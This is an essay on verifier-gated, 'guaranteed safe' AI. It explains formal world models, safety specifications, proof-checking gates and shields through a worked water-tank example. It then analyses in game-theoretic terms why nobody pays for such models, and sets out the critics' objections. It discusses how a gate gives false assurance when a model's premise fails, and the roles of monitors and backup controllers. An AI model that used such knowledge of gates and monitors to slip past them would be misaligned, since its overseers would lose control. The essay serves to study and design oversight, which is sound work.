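# The missing-user problem for formal models of the physical and social world

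## Formal world models and verifier-gated AI

The missing-user problem is an obstacle to one proposal for making powerful AI safe, in which an AI system may act only after a separate program, the gate, has checked a proof that the action is safe. Such a proof needs a formal world model, a mathematical description of how part of the world behaves that is precise enough for a machine to check proofs about it. Nobody can build the gate without the model, but until some AI system works behind a gate, the gate gives nobody a reason to pay for the model. Whether someone else might pay depends on how the model's standalone value, which is what it is worth to a person or firm that has no gated AI, compares with the modelling cost, which is the cost of building the model, validating it against reality and keeping it current.

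The tools come from formal methods, which are well-established techniques in computing for specifying systems mathematically and proving properties of them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, date the routine use of automatic provers on chip designs and critical software to about 2000. The proposal for AI would extend the proof to the environment the software acts in.

### Model, specification, verifier

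Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the proposal its usual definitions. They argue that because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, the developer of a dangerous system should present a quantitative safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean the family of approaches that would produce the numbers for this case from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

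The world model must predict what would happen if the AI produced a given output. It is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) that takes a state of the world from S and an action from A, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI will observe of it. It returns a set because modellers cannot assign probabilities to everything they do not know. A water company may know from its records how often a pump fails but have no defensible figure for the chance of sabotage. Uncertainty about pump failure is Bayesian, uncertainty about sabotage is Knightian, and a set of distributions can represent both. The model can leave out most of the world, but it must include every effect of the AI that bears on the specification, where feasible with a margin on the pessimistic side.

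A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. The number might be the probability that a reservoir never overflows while the policy controls it. Many rewards that AI systems learn to maximise have no upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require one for specifications so that a system can satisfy them completely and then has no incentive to extract more.

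The verifier is a program that checks a proof that an action, or a whole controller, meets the specification in the world model. The checkable evidence it receives is called the proof certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" more loosely and rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and automated red-teaming is level 4. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, because methods at those levels quantify what they have left unexamined or the risk that remains.

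### What happens at the gate

A verifier-gated AI is an AI system whose outputs take effect only if a verifier accepts them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a programme at the British public research funder ARIA, calls the gate a "gatekeeper".

Before the AI does anything, people audit the world model and the specification, because every later proof depends on them. The AI system then proposes an action, or a controller that will choose many actions. The same system, or another that specialises in proofs, searches for a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the model and writes it as a certificate. The verifier checks the certificate. If it is valid, the gate releases the action to the valve, switch or payment system. If it is not, the AI may revise its proposal and try again. If no valid certificate arrives in time, a fallback runs.

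The fallback needs its own guarantee, because switching off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in motion. Dalrymple therefore asks for a backup policy that gives up some performance to satisfy the specification in a wider range of situations.

This works without anyone having to trust the AI, because checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to its input. In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula used the same asymmetry in proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its compliance. Two recent proposals apply the idea to AI agents, systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the agent to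 prove that the particular call it has chosen keeps a contract. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach a compact cryptographic proof to selected actions. In some versions, a checker can verify this proof without seeing the private data behind it. People must still trust the world model, the specification, the small checking program, and the equipment that senses the world and carries out the action.

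Gates like this already run in small worlds. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and some of the errors can be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added a "shield" to the training loop. They compute it in advance from the specification and a coarse, deliberately conservative model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or lets it choose and replaces only unsafe choices. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the work to a few commands. It writes out the model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 0.001. Its demonstration worlds are grids with lava in some cells. Because these worlds are already programs, getting a model of them takes almost no extra work, but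 somebody has to write the model for a real reservoir.

### A tank with a gate

A tank holds from 0 to 10 units of water. In each step, its users draw d units, where the demand d is 1, 2 or 3, and an AI system chooses an inflow u from 0 to 4. In the world model, each step takes the tank from level x to level x + u − d. The model puts no probabilities on d, so the uncertainty is Knightian. The specification is that the level stays between 0 and 10 at every step. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses a similar example, with a 100-litre tank, an inflow of 0 to 2 and an outflow of 0 or 1.

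The gate accepts an inflow only if both of these hold:

- x + u − 1 ≤ 10, so that the tank does not overflow even when users draw the least;
- x + u − 3 ≥ 0, so that it does not run short even when they draw the most.

The certificate is the two sums, and the verifier compares them with 10 and 0. Suppose the level is 9 and the AI proposes an inflow of 4. The first sum is 12, which is above 10, so the gate rejects the proposal. The AI then proposes 2, the sums are 10 and 8, and the valve opens.

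The gate is useful only because it accepts at least one inflow at every level from 0 to 10. The two conditions require u to be at least 3 − x and at most 11 − x. At levels 0, 1 and 2, the inflow must be at least 3, 2 and 1 respectively, which the valve can deliver. From level 3 to level 7, every inflow passes. At levels 8, 9 and 10, the inflow may be at most 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Any accepted inflow leaves the tank between 0 and 10, so the same argument covers every later step. The fallback can be much simpler than the AI. A rule that adds 3 units when the level is below 5 and nothing otherwise also passes the gate at every level.

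Suppose real demand reaches 5 when the tank is at level 4. The gate accepts an inflow of 0, because 4 + 0 − 3 is 1, and the tank falls one unit short of demand. The proof is valid, but its premise that demand never exceeds 3 is false.

The modeller can widen the premise to allow demand from 1 to 4. Every level then still has an acceptable inflow, though at level 0 only the maximum of 4 will do. With demand from 1 to 5, no gate can give the guarantee, because the valve adds at most 4 units a step and a long enough run of 5s empties the tank from any level. A gate that checked only the next step would miss this. At level 1 it would accept an inflow of 4, since 1 + 4 − 5 is 0, and at level 0 it would have no acceptable inflow left. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a shield to avoid every state from which the environment can force a later violation. With demand up to 5, that rule excludes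 level 0, then level 1, and eventually all eleven levels, so the engineer needs a bigger valve.

A meter on the outflow would give some protection. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and here a single reading of 4 would be reason enough to switch to a backup. They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand for the tank, the guaranteed probability over a thousand steps is about 37 per cent. If ε is one in a million, it is 99.9 per cent. The actual probability may be higher, since one heavy draw on a full tank does no harm, but the proof guarantees only the bound.

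### Learned models, simulators and informal models

In robotics, the phrase "world model" now usually has a different meaning. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a learned or hybrid predictive model of how an agent and its environment evolve together. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) has a similar definition, and the systems it surveys are mostly video generators that predict what a robot's camera will record next. A learned world model of the tank would be a neural network trained on years of readings. Given a level of 6 and an inflow of 2, it might predict a level of 6.1. That prediction is useful for planning but nearly useless for the gate, which needs a lower bound on the level. An auditor also can't find the assumption that demand never exceeds 3 by inspecting the network.

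Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods are also prone to confident error in unfamiliar situations. On their 0-to-5 scale for world models, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

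Machine learning can still help produce a formal model. In *Dynamic Shielding*, the program infers a finite automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions, from the behaviour it has observed, then uses the automaton to compute its shield. One can prove theorems about the automaton, but those proofs don't show that it matches the system. Early in training, when there is little data, the method often blocks safe actions.

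A simulator plays out one course of events at a time. A million simulated years of the tank without a shortage are good evidence, but they don't show what happens under a sequence of demands that was never simulated, whereas the two inequalities cover every sequence. The categories overlap. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) counts learned simulators among its world models, and a simulator with sufficiently exact rules can also be a formal model, as the lava grids are.

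Most engineering knowledge is in drawings, spreadsheets and habits rather than in any of these forms. These informal models may contain facts that the formal one lacks, such as the need to fill the tank before a big football match. But they depend on a reader who knows when a rule applies, and a verifier cannot make that judgement.

### Physical and social worlds

The physical world in these proposals covers machines, power grids and living organisms. Much of it consists of cyber-physical systems, such as grids and aircraft, in which software controls or responds to physical processes. Exact physics would not be enough to model all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed because nobody can deduce them from physical law.

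The social world consists of rules, institutions and human behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro are the most ambitious about modelling it. They hold that social systems, like physical and digital ones, can be modelled precisely as formal systems, and they sketch "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks an action against a formal rule before the action happens. Higher-level contracts would fix, for example, the voting procedure for changing lower-level ones. This is plausible for the rules, since a voting procedure is already close to being a program, but what people do under the rules is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. Instead of predicting what each person will do, they propose that the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check the specification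 against every one.

The tank example already works this way. "Between 1 and 3 units" is a claim about how people use their taps, and it needs no theory of why they turn them on. The same difficulty arises, because a set of behaviours wide enough to be true may leave the gate with nothing it can accept. A modeller also cannot always keep the social part separate. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the pattern of demand on the power grid, so a model of the grid has to connect with a model of the epidemic and the government's response.

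Verified software alone would not be enough to prevent a blackout or a poisoning, because a proof about a program concerns its output for a given input, and these harms happen outside the program. For that reason, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 restatement of the ARIA thesis, still aims to extend formal modelling from pure software to physical dynamics, random environments and learned components, even though the programme now begins with cybersecurity.

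## The argument that formal world models have no user

The argument has three premises:

1. Without verifier-gated AI, a formal world model is worth less than it costs.
2. Verifier-gated AI needs a formal world model.
3. Whoever could build the model will pay for it only if somebody builds the gate, and whoever could build the gate will pay for it only if somebody builds the model.

The conclusion is that nobody builds either. For the water tank, the company would have to pay engineers to measure demand, commit to a range, and defend that range to an auditor. If a float valve already runs the tank well enough, the company would get little for its money.

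The argument also assumes that the model and the gate together are worth more than they cost. If they aren't, that alone would explain the lack of demand.

The argument has no standard statement, but several people have published parts of it. The closest is the 2024 thesis for ARIA's programme, in which Dalrymple lists three sceptical claims that the programme should challenge: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a system trained to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that even if such systems existed "no one would really use them", because the economy would adopt mainstream AI. The third claim is about customers for the gated AI and leaves open who would pay for the world model before those customers exist. After public feedback on his first version, Dalrymple moved the first call for application teams from last in the funding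 sequence to second, so that the teams could say early what users needed.

Omohundro writes that people can already model systems formally, but the work is laborious and they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high. Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts in a podcast interview (*Guaranteed Safe AI?*, The Cognitive Revolution) that modeling even one domain would take a massive effort. He is optimistic because he expects the appetite for such efforts to grow as AI advances. He is predicting that users will appear, but somebody would still have to pay for the model before they do.

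### A game with two builders

Suppose one firm can build the model at cost K and another can build the gate at cost G. Together the two are worth V, which the firms share equally. The model alone is worth s to the modeller, and the gate alone is worth nothing. As an illustration, let K = 40, G = 30, V = 100 and s = 5, in millions of pounds. Each cell of the table gives the modeller's payoff first and the gate builder's second.

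| | Gate builder builds | Gate builder waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Modeller builds** | 10, 20 | −35, 0 |
| **Modeller waits** | 0, −30 | 0, 0 |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. "Both build" is an equilibrium because the modeller gets 50 − 40 = 10 and the gate builder gets 50 − 30 = 20, and either would drop to 0 by withdrawing. "Neither builds" is also an equilibrium, because a modeller who builds alone gets 5 − 40 = −35 and a gate builder who builds alone gets −30. The firms are jointly 30 better off if both build, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

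Building a model is worthwhile only if the modeller is at least about 78 per cent sure that a gate will follow. If it puts that probability at p, it expects 50p + 5(1 − p) from building, which covers the cost of 40 only when p is at least 35/45. In general, p must be at least (K − s)/(V/2 − s). The gate builder needs to be only 60 per cent sure of getting a model, since 50 × 0.6 = 30.

Game theorists have a rough test, called risk dominance, for which of two equilibria cautious players will settle on. It multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The product is 35 × 30 = 1,050 for "neither builds" and 10 × 20 = 200 for "both build". The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, so two firms that are unsure of each other will probably both wait. Splitting the 100 differently doesn't change this. The modeller needs at least 40 and the gate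 builder at least 30, and both equilibria remain under every split within those limits.

### Coordination failure in economics

The economists Farrell and Saloner studied this structure in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). They asked whether an industry can stay stuck on an old technical standard when every firm would prefer a new one. It can't if the firms know each other's preferences and can move in turn, because the first firm switches knowing that the others will follow. The same reasoning applies to the model and the gate. A modeller who knows that the gate builder would gain 20 by following can spend its 40 and collect its 10. Premise 3 is therefore false whenever one side can go first and be sure the other will follow.

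Farrell and Saloner found that the trap returns when firms are unsure of each other's preferences. Each firm may mildly favour the change but still wait for another to move first. Gated AI seems closer to this case, since a modeller can't easily know whether an AI developer would accept a gate that delays or blocks some of its product's actions.

Going first also weakens the modeller's bargaining position. Suppose the firms have not agreed a split in advance. Once the modeller has spent its 40, adding the gate would create a further gain of 100 − 30 − 5 = 65. If the firms divide that gain equally, the modeller ends up with 5 + 32.5 = 37.5, a loss of 2.5. Economists call this problem hold-up. A contract signed before the work starts would prevent it, if the parties can describe the unbuilt model precisely enough to enforce the contract.

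In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Katz and Shapiro studied products whose value depends on how many other people use them, and showed that buyers' expectations can be self-fulfilling. This often happens with complementary goods. People buy a games console if they expect games for it, and studios write the games if they expect people to buy the console. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), they showed that a firm that owns a technology may sell it below cost at first, because it can recover the money once others have adopted it. Dalrymple made the programme's modelling language and tools open source by default, which makes them easier to adopt but leaves no private owner with a reason to subsidise the first users.

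*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models a poor economy in which factories might be profitable only if many opened at once. In the simplest version, the economy cannot get trapped without factories, because a factory that loses money lowers total income and so does not help the others. A trap requires an investment that loses money for its owner but still makes other investments more profitable. One of the paper's examples is a railway that factories need before they will open, but that nobody will build without factories to use it.

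The formal world model resembles the railway. It loses 35 if built alone, but it adds 50 to the gate builder's payoff from building. It also has a large fixed cost that several users could share. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that developers could reuse a world model and specification when they replace one AI system with another, which would spread the cost over time.

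Dalrymple's thesis also includes a two-player game, but its players are rival AI developers. Each chooses between mainstream AI and AI that it uses only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his main case, the restriction lasts 10 years, during which developers earn 16.9 per cent of the unrestricted profit. With a discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year, the safe strategy keeps about 66 per cent of the unrestricted value. The result is a stag hunt, like the game above, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. Dalrymple estimates that the restriction is currently perceived as lasting 30 years and leaving 3 per cent of the profit. At the same discount rate, the safe strategy would then keep only about 23 per cent of the value, and the game would be a deadlock, in which neither developer wants to cooperate even if the other would.

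No player in Dalrymple's game decides whether to pay for a world model, but the game still affects the modeller. If rival developers are deadlocked, no gate builder will follow, and the modeller should put p close to zero.

### Five ways out

Each of the following changes would end the equilibrium in which neither builds, or make it easier to leave.

| Change | What it does in the example | Who could make it |
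|---|---|---|
| Raise s, the standalone value | Above 40, the modeller builds without waiting; at 30, it needs 50 per cent confidence instead of 78 | Engineering firms or software vendors with a use for the model now |
| Subsidise K | A grant above 35 makes building pay even if no gate follows | A public funder or a philanthropist |
| Penalise ungated AI | The gate builder gains more by following | A regulator, or an insurer that charges more for ungated systems |
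| Let one firm build both parts | It pays 70 and receives 100 | A large AI developer or infrastructure operator |
| Let K fall | Below 5, the modeller builds without waiting; at 20, it needs 33 per cent confidence | Makers of modelling tools, including AI developers |

Instead of giving a grant, the funder could promise to cover the modeller's loss of 35 if no gate appears. The funder would pay nothing if the modeller builds and the gate builder follows. But it would risk the full 35, so it would have to make the judgement about p that the modeller was unwilling to bet on.

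Penalties work less directly than they seem to. Suppose a regulator fines an AI firm 25 for running without a working gate. As long as no model exists, a firm that pays 30 for the gate still can't make it work, so it also pays the fine and ends at −55 instead of −25. "Neither builds" is therefore still an equilibrium. Once a model exists, however, the fine raises the gain from building the gate from 20 to 45, so the modeller can be more confident that the gate builder will follow. The fine may also persuade the AI firm to pay for both parts. A firm that could capture only 50 of the 100 would lose 20 by doing so, which it would not accept voluntarily but would prefer to a fine of 25. The firm could also withdraw the AI system, which the regulator may or may not want.

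A single firm doesn't face the coordination problem, because it decides on both investments at once. Two firms can get the same result with a contract that commits each to build if the other does. In either case, somebody has to understand both the AI system and, say, the water network. Outsiders also need some way to audit the model, because its owner profits when the AI system passes the gate.

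A fall in K would need no agreement between the firms, but cheaper proofs would mainly reduce G. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to automate the proofs and leave people with the hard part, specifying the right properties. If G fell from 30 to 5, the gate builder would need only 10 per cent confidence to go ahead. This would make it a more reliable partner, but the modeller would still lose 35 if no gate followed. K falls only if AI also helps to write models, validate them against reality and keep them current.

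ARIA's programme has shifted between these options. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards cheaper formal modelling and verified systems that make society more resilient without such an agreement. In the game's terms, the programme now relies less on p and tries to raise s and lower K. AI developers could themselves be a source of s because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), they want difficult, checkable tasks to train their next models on.

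### How well the premises hold

Premise 1, that a formal model without gated AI costs more than it is worth, is false as a general claim. Engineers already use formal models in some safety-critical systems, and Ammann names passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as present or near-future applications. This is consistent with Omohundro's remark about high stakes. Where failure is expensive enough, s exceeds K and somebody builds the model. The premise therefore has to be tested one domain at a time. It is most likely to hold where failures cost little, or where the people who suffer them are not the ones who would pay for the model.

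Existing models also cover only what their owners needed. A proof that two trains can never occupy the same section of track requires a model of signals and points. A gate for an AI that rewrites the timetable might also need a model of crews, passengers and maintenance. The owner of the signalling model would have to pay for that extension, and so would face the original choice again on a smaller scale.

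Dalrymple's approach to choosing early applications also supports the premise. He looks for ones in which a predictor or controller already exists, even if it is approximate or costly, so that the programme can compare its results with current practice. Operators in such fields already get a lot of value from their spreadsheets and simulators, so s is only the value the formal model adds to them, which may be much less than the total value of modelling the system.

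Whether a gate needs a formal world model, as premise 2 claims, depends on how good the model has to be. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold that every interactive system needs a model of its world to work out effective behaviour, and that assurance requires this model to be accurate. In an autonomous vehicle, machine learning builds the model from sensor data. They describe a "dependability perspective", which holds that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built this way.

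In response to similar worries, Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being precise, just as a range for the tank's demand can be true without predicting any one draw. Her most ambitious example is a check that a virus can't infect people. The check would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell, rather than simulate a human body. She acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities and would reject some useful gene therapies. She adds that when a backup controller is ready to take over, the gate only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, so the model only needs to be good over a short period.

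One of Ammann's examples is weaker than she suggests. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as she notes, the approximation has no proven limit on its error, so a proof about the springs would establish nothing certain about the rubber. She proposes the same remedy as for the tank, a monitor and a backup, but part of the guarantee then has to come from the backup.

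In the game, a rough model reduces K, but it also reduces V, because the gate has to reject actions that a better model would show to be safe. Suppose K falls to 10 and V to 80. The modeller then needs only 14 per cent confidence that a gate will follow, while the gate builder needs 75 per cent confidence in getting a model, up from 60. The joint gain rises from 30 to 40, so the rough model is the better investment with these numbers, but the gate builder has more reason to hesitate. If V fell below 60, the gate builder's half would no longer cover its cost of 30, and no amount of confidence would persuade it to build.

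Premise 3, that each builder waits for the other, looks weakest where the two can talk. A grid operator and an AI developer could sign a contract now to share the gain of 30. If they don't, the most likely reason is that at least one of them doubts the figure of 40 or the figure of 100.

### Technical impossibility and public goods

Money could solve the problem of a missing user. If a funder paid the full cost, K, and engineers still could not produce a sound and useful model, the problem would be technical. Either problem would explain why few formal world models exist, so we can't tell from their scarcity which one is the cause.

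In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can cover only simplified and uncertain representations of the world, so people should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers had a guarantee that the Mars landing software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

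Ammann answers partly by defending rough models and partly by narrowing the claim. She says her approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, and she does not recommend it for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on her essay, complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent need to make present AI safe to argue that it is important.

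His complaint also bears on the missing-user argument, which must take K and V from the same domain. A model of a water network may be affordable, but it would only allow an AI to run a water network, which is worth much less than making AI safe in general. Anyone who takes K from the water network and V from all of AI will infer a coordination failure when there may be only a modest product with modest demand.

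Under-provision of a public good is a separate problem. A public good is one that many people can use at once and that its supplier can't easily keep from those who don't pay. Suppose 40 of the 100 in the example goes to people who live downstream of a safer dam and pay nothing for it. The two builders then share the remaining 60 equally, so the modeller spends 40 to get 30, and "both build" is no longer an equilibrium. Contracts and confidence can't help, because the builders' joint cost of 70 is more than the 60 they can collect. Somebody has to charge the people downstream, perhaps through taxes, or make the dam's owner liable for the risk.

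Free riding can also happen among users. If ten AI firms would each gain 20 from a freely available model that costs 40, the total gain is 200, but no single firm will pay for it. The model has users, since all ten firms want it, but there is no way to collect 4 from each. An owner who could keep the model private could solve this by selling access.

Dalrymple made the programme's modelling language and proof checker open to everyone, but let teams that build models for particular industries keep those models as private property. The 2024 thesis thus treats the tools for building a world model as a public good, and the finished model as something a firm might sell. Two years later, Ammann still lists the maintenance and governance of the shared tools after the programme's funding ends among the questions she has not settled.

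## The view that a formal guarantee is not worth its price

Some critics think a formal world model and its gate are together not worth what they cost, a view ARIA set out to disprove with its programme. They think formal world models have no buyers because the models are poor value, and would still be poor value if gated AI went on sale tomorrow. If the two builders in the example would together get less than the 70 they spend, they are right to wait, and there is no circular dependence to resolve.

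### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds came to this debate from software testing. He maintains Hypothesis, a library that runs a program on many random inputs and checks whether it violates properties that should always hold. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Errors can arise between any two of these. A proof can rule out errors between the specification and the implementation. Hypothesis skips the specification and tests the implementation against the properties, which is why about a million developers can use it without training in logic.

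He thinks a world model only moves the problem of the gap to reality. He prefers threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or would not happen. For the water tank, the list might include a heatwave, a burst main, a stuck valve and a hacked level sensor. The formal modeller needs this list too, because the premise that demand never exceeds 3 is only as good as the search for reasons it might. Once the list exists, an overflow pipe and a low-level alarm may deal with most of it for much less money than a proof.

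Hatfield-Dodds's main example is DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI design tools to refuse any design that is not "provably safe for humans", and they want synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they run. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not yet know what much of human genetic material does. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark had a simpler check in mind. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

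That version is far more practical, but it partly supports Hatfield-Dodds's view. All the biology is now in the board's list, which experts would compile by a kind of threat modelling, and the formal part covers only the machine and its lock. If other proposals narrow in the same way when engineers try to build them, there may be few customers for world models, even if there are some for gates.

He also expects ordinary machine learning to win at the tasks it does best, so people will deploy it and still have to deal with its risks. This is his answer to those who hope to use AI to write verified software and then do without generally capable AI. He thinks a passive tool is unstable as a safety measure too, because anyone can put it in a loop that asks which action is best and sends the answer to a robot. A gate would stop that loop only if it were in front of the robot, so the value of gated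 AI depends on how much important equipment is behind gates.

Some people who favor the project also have doubts about models. When Omohundro (2024) invited questions in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Jobst Heitzig praised the project and asked what a guarantee guarantees if every model is partly wrong. Joar Skalse, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has answered that a guarantee can be useful without a perfect model, as in cryptography and aircraft controllers. A cryptographic proof might assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, and it does not cover a stolen laptop. People rely on it because it shows which assumptions to worry about. Like his co-authors, Skalse would also monitor the running system. He expects building good world models to be hard, but no harder than solving the problems in other approaches to AI safety.

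Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This goes too far, because the proof for the tank is conditional and the operator learns from the meter that the condition has failed. His objection is stronger if it is about price. The customer has to pay for the meter and the backup controller as well as the proof, and the proof adds little if the other two already make failures rare enough.

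### Incomplete rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson argues that proving a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money even if nobody were worried about AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he says, several examples should come to mind, and none do. He therefore thinks such proofs already have potential users, but nobody has a product to offer them.

Dickson gives two reasons why the product might be impossible for now. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with such rules, the prover would need the initial conditions, meaning the state of the relevant part of the world at the start. He illustrates the difficulty with a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measurement is no easier, since scientists at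 Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He concludes that no one will soon prove what a new virus would do to a person.

Omohundro replies that engineers work from simplified models rather than from atoms. Physicists know the laws that govern matter at everyday energies very accurately, and each branch of engineering has tested its own models by experiment and tied them to those laws. A chip designer who follows the layout rules gets a working chip without simulating its electrons. Critics in the same discussion answer that each simplification works only in its own domain, so the ones for optical fibre are no use for friction, and that engineers often overbuild a structure precisely because they cannot model everything that might affect it. Both sides can be right, because the layered models make a proof about a particular bridge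 or chip plausible but give little reason to expect that a model of one domain will make the next one easy to build.

Omohundro also replies that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them easy. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer only has to prove that her own program stops, and she can write it with the proof in mind. Similarly, a water company could fit the tank with an outlet too narrow to pass more than 3 units per step. The premise about demand would then depend on the outlet instead of customers' habits. But the company would have to buy the outlet, and its customers would have to accept the lower flow. Omohundro himself expects a difficult transition in which older equipment not designed for verification remains open to attack.

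He answers the point about initial conditions with a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the distance from the resting position, the motion follows m·x″ = −k·x. One can simulate this step by step from a known position and speed v. One can also prove that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, and so |x| ≤ √(2E/k) at all times. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position. The proof requires only a limit on the energy, not the starting position. Friction would remove energy, so the bound would still hold, but someone pushing the weight could add energy and break it.

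Ammann's virus check applies the same idea to biology by comparing proteins in pairs instead of simulating a body. The idea works best where a quantity such as energy is conserved or where a wall or pipe imposes a limit. Omohundro's critics doubt that any comparable shortcut exists for a brain or a large neural network. He agrees that intelligent systems are hard to predict, and would limit what they can do rather than try to predict them.

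Setting those limits is also difficult when the harm falls outside the system. One commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program whose innocent requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. A proof that the program does what its author wanted would not rule this out. To do that, the world model would have to include the bug and every other system on the internet that the program might reach.

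Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misreads Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specification can concern the probability of harm. Ammann lists several kinds of proof that fall between certainty and a rough estimate. One establishes a sound bound, for example that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. A weaker kind shows only that a calculation would approach a correct bound if it ran for long enough. Probabilistic guarantees answer Dickson's charge, but whether a bound is worth proving depends on how low it is. A 1 per cent bound may be fine for a warm component but is no use for a DNA synthesiser that handles thousands of orders a year.

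Finally, Dickson points out that the buyer must still check that the machine she has is the one the proof describes. A defective transistor or a hidden backdoor would make the proof irrelevant. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the proof to a particular system and tamper-resistant hardware to protect it. Both measures seem feasible, but they make the guarantee more expensive.

### Why engineers seldom buy proofs

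Dickson infers from the lack of proofs that nobody can supply them. In software, proofs are certainly possible, but people who sell formal methods say that customers mostly do not want them. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes Galois, an employee-owned company of about 110 people, as a "contract research shop". Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* reports that most sales conversations end without a project that would help the client. These people had agreed to talk, so interest is presumably lower among everyone else.

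Formal guarantees are hard to sell partly because their benefits come late. When a client asks Galois what a few months and a modest budget would buy, the answer may be some definitions. Galois then suggests a project four times as long with eight times the budget, and the client usually does not call back. By contrast, a few tests find a few bugs on the first day.

Many clients also put almost no value on extra correctness. They have already allowed for the cost of bugs, or have designed the product to keep working despite them. Galois was surprised to find this even among companies whose products fly or drive. One maker of high-assurance systems thought its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and did not expect to win sales by improving it. The company was troubled instead by compliance testing, which required its engineers to write millions of tests by hand before it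 could sell anything.

A client who does want better software can often get it more cheaply without a proof. If the team has few tests and does not review its code, writing tests and reviewing code will help more per pound. A proof makes sense after these measures, and Galois says this limits the market to a tiny number of critical components owned by very cautious, rich organisations. A consultant who writes the newsletter Computer Things sells only checks on the design, but the companies that care most about correctness want verification from the design down to the code. The consultant therefore needs clients who are afraid of bugs, "but not TOO afraid".

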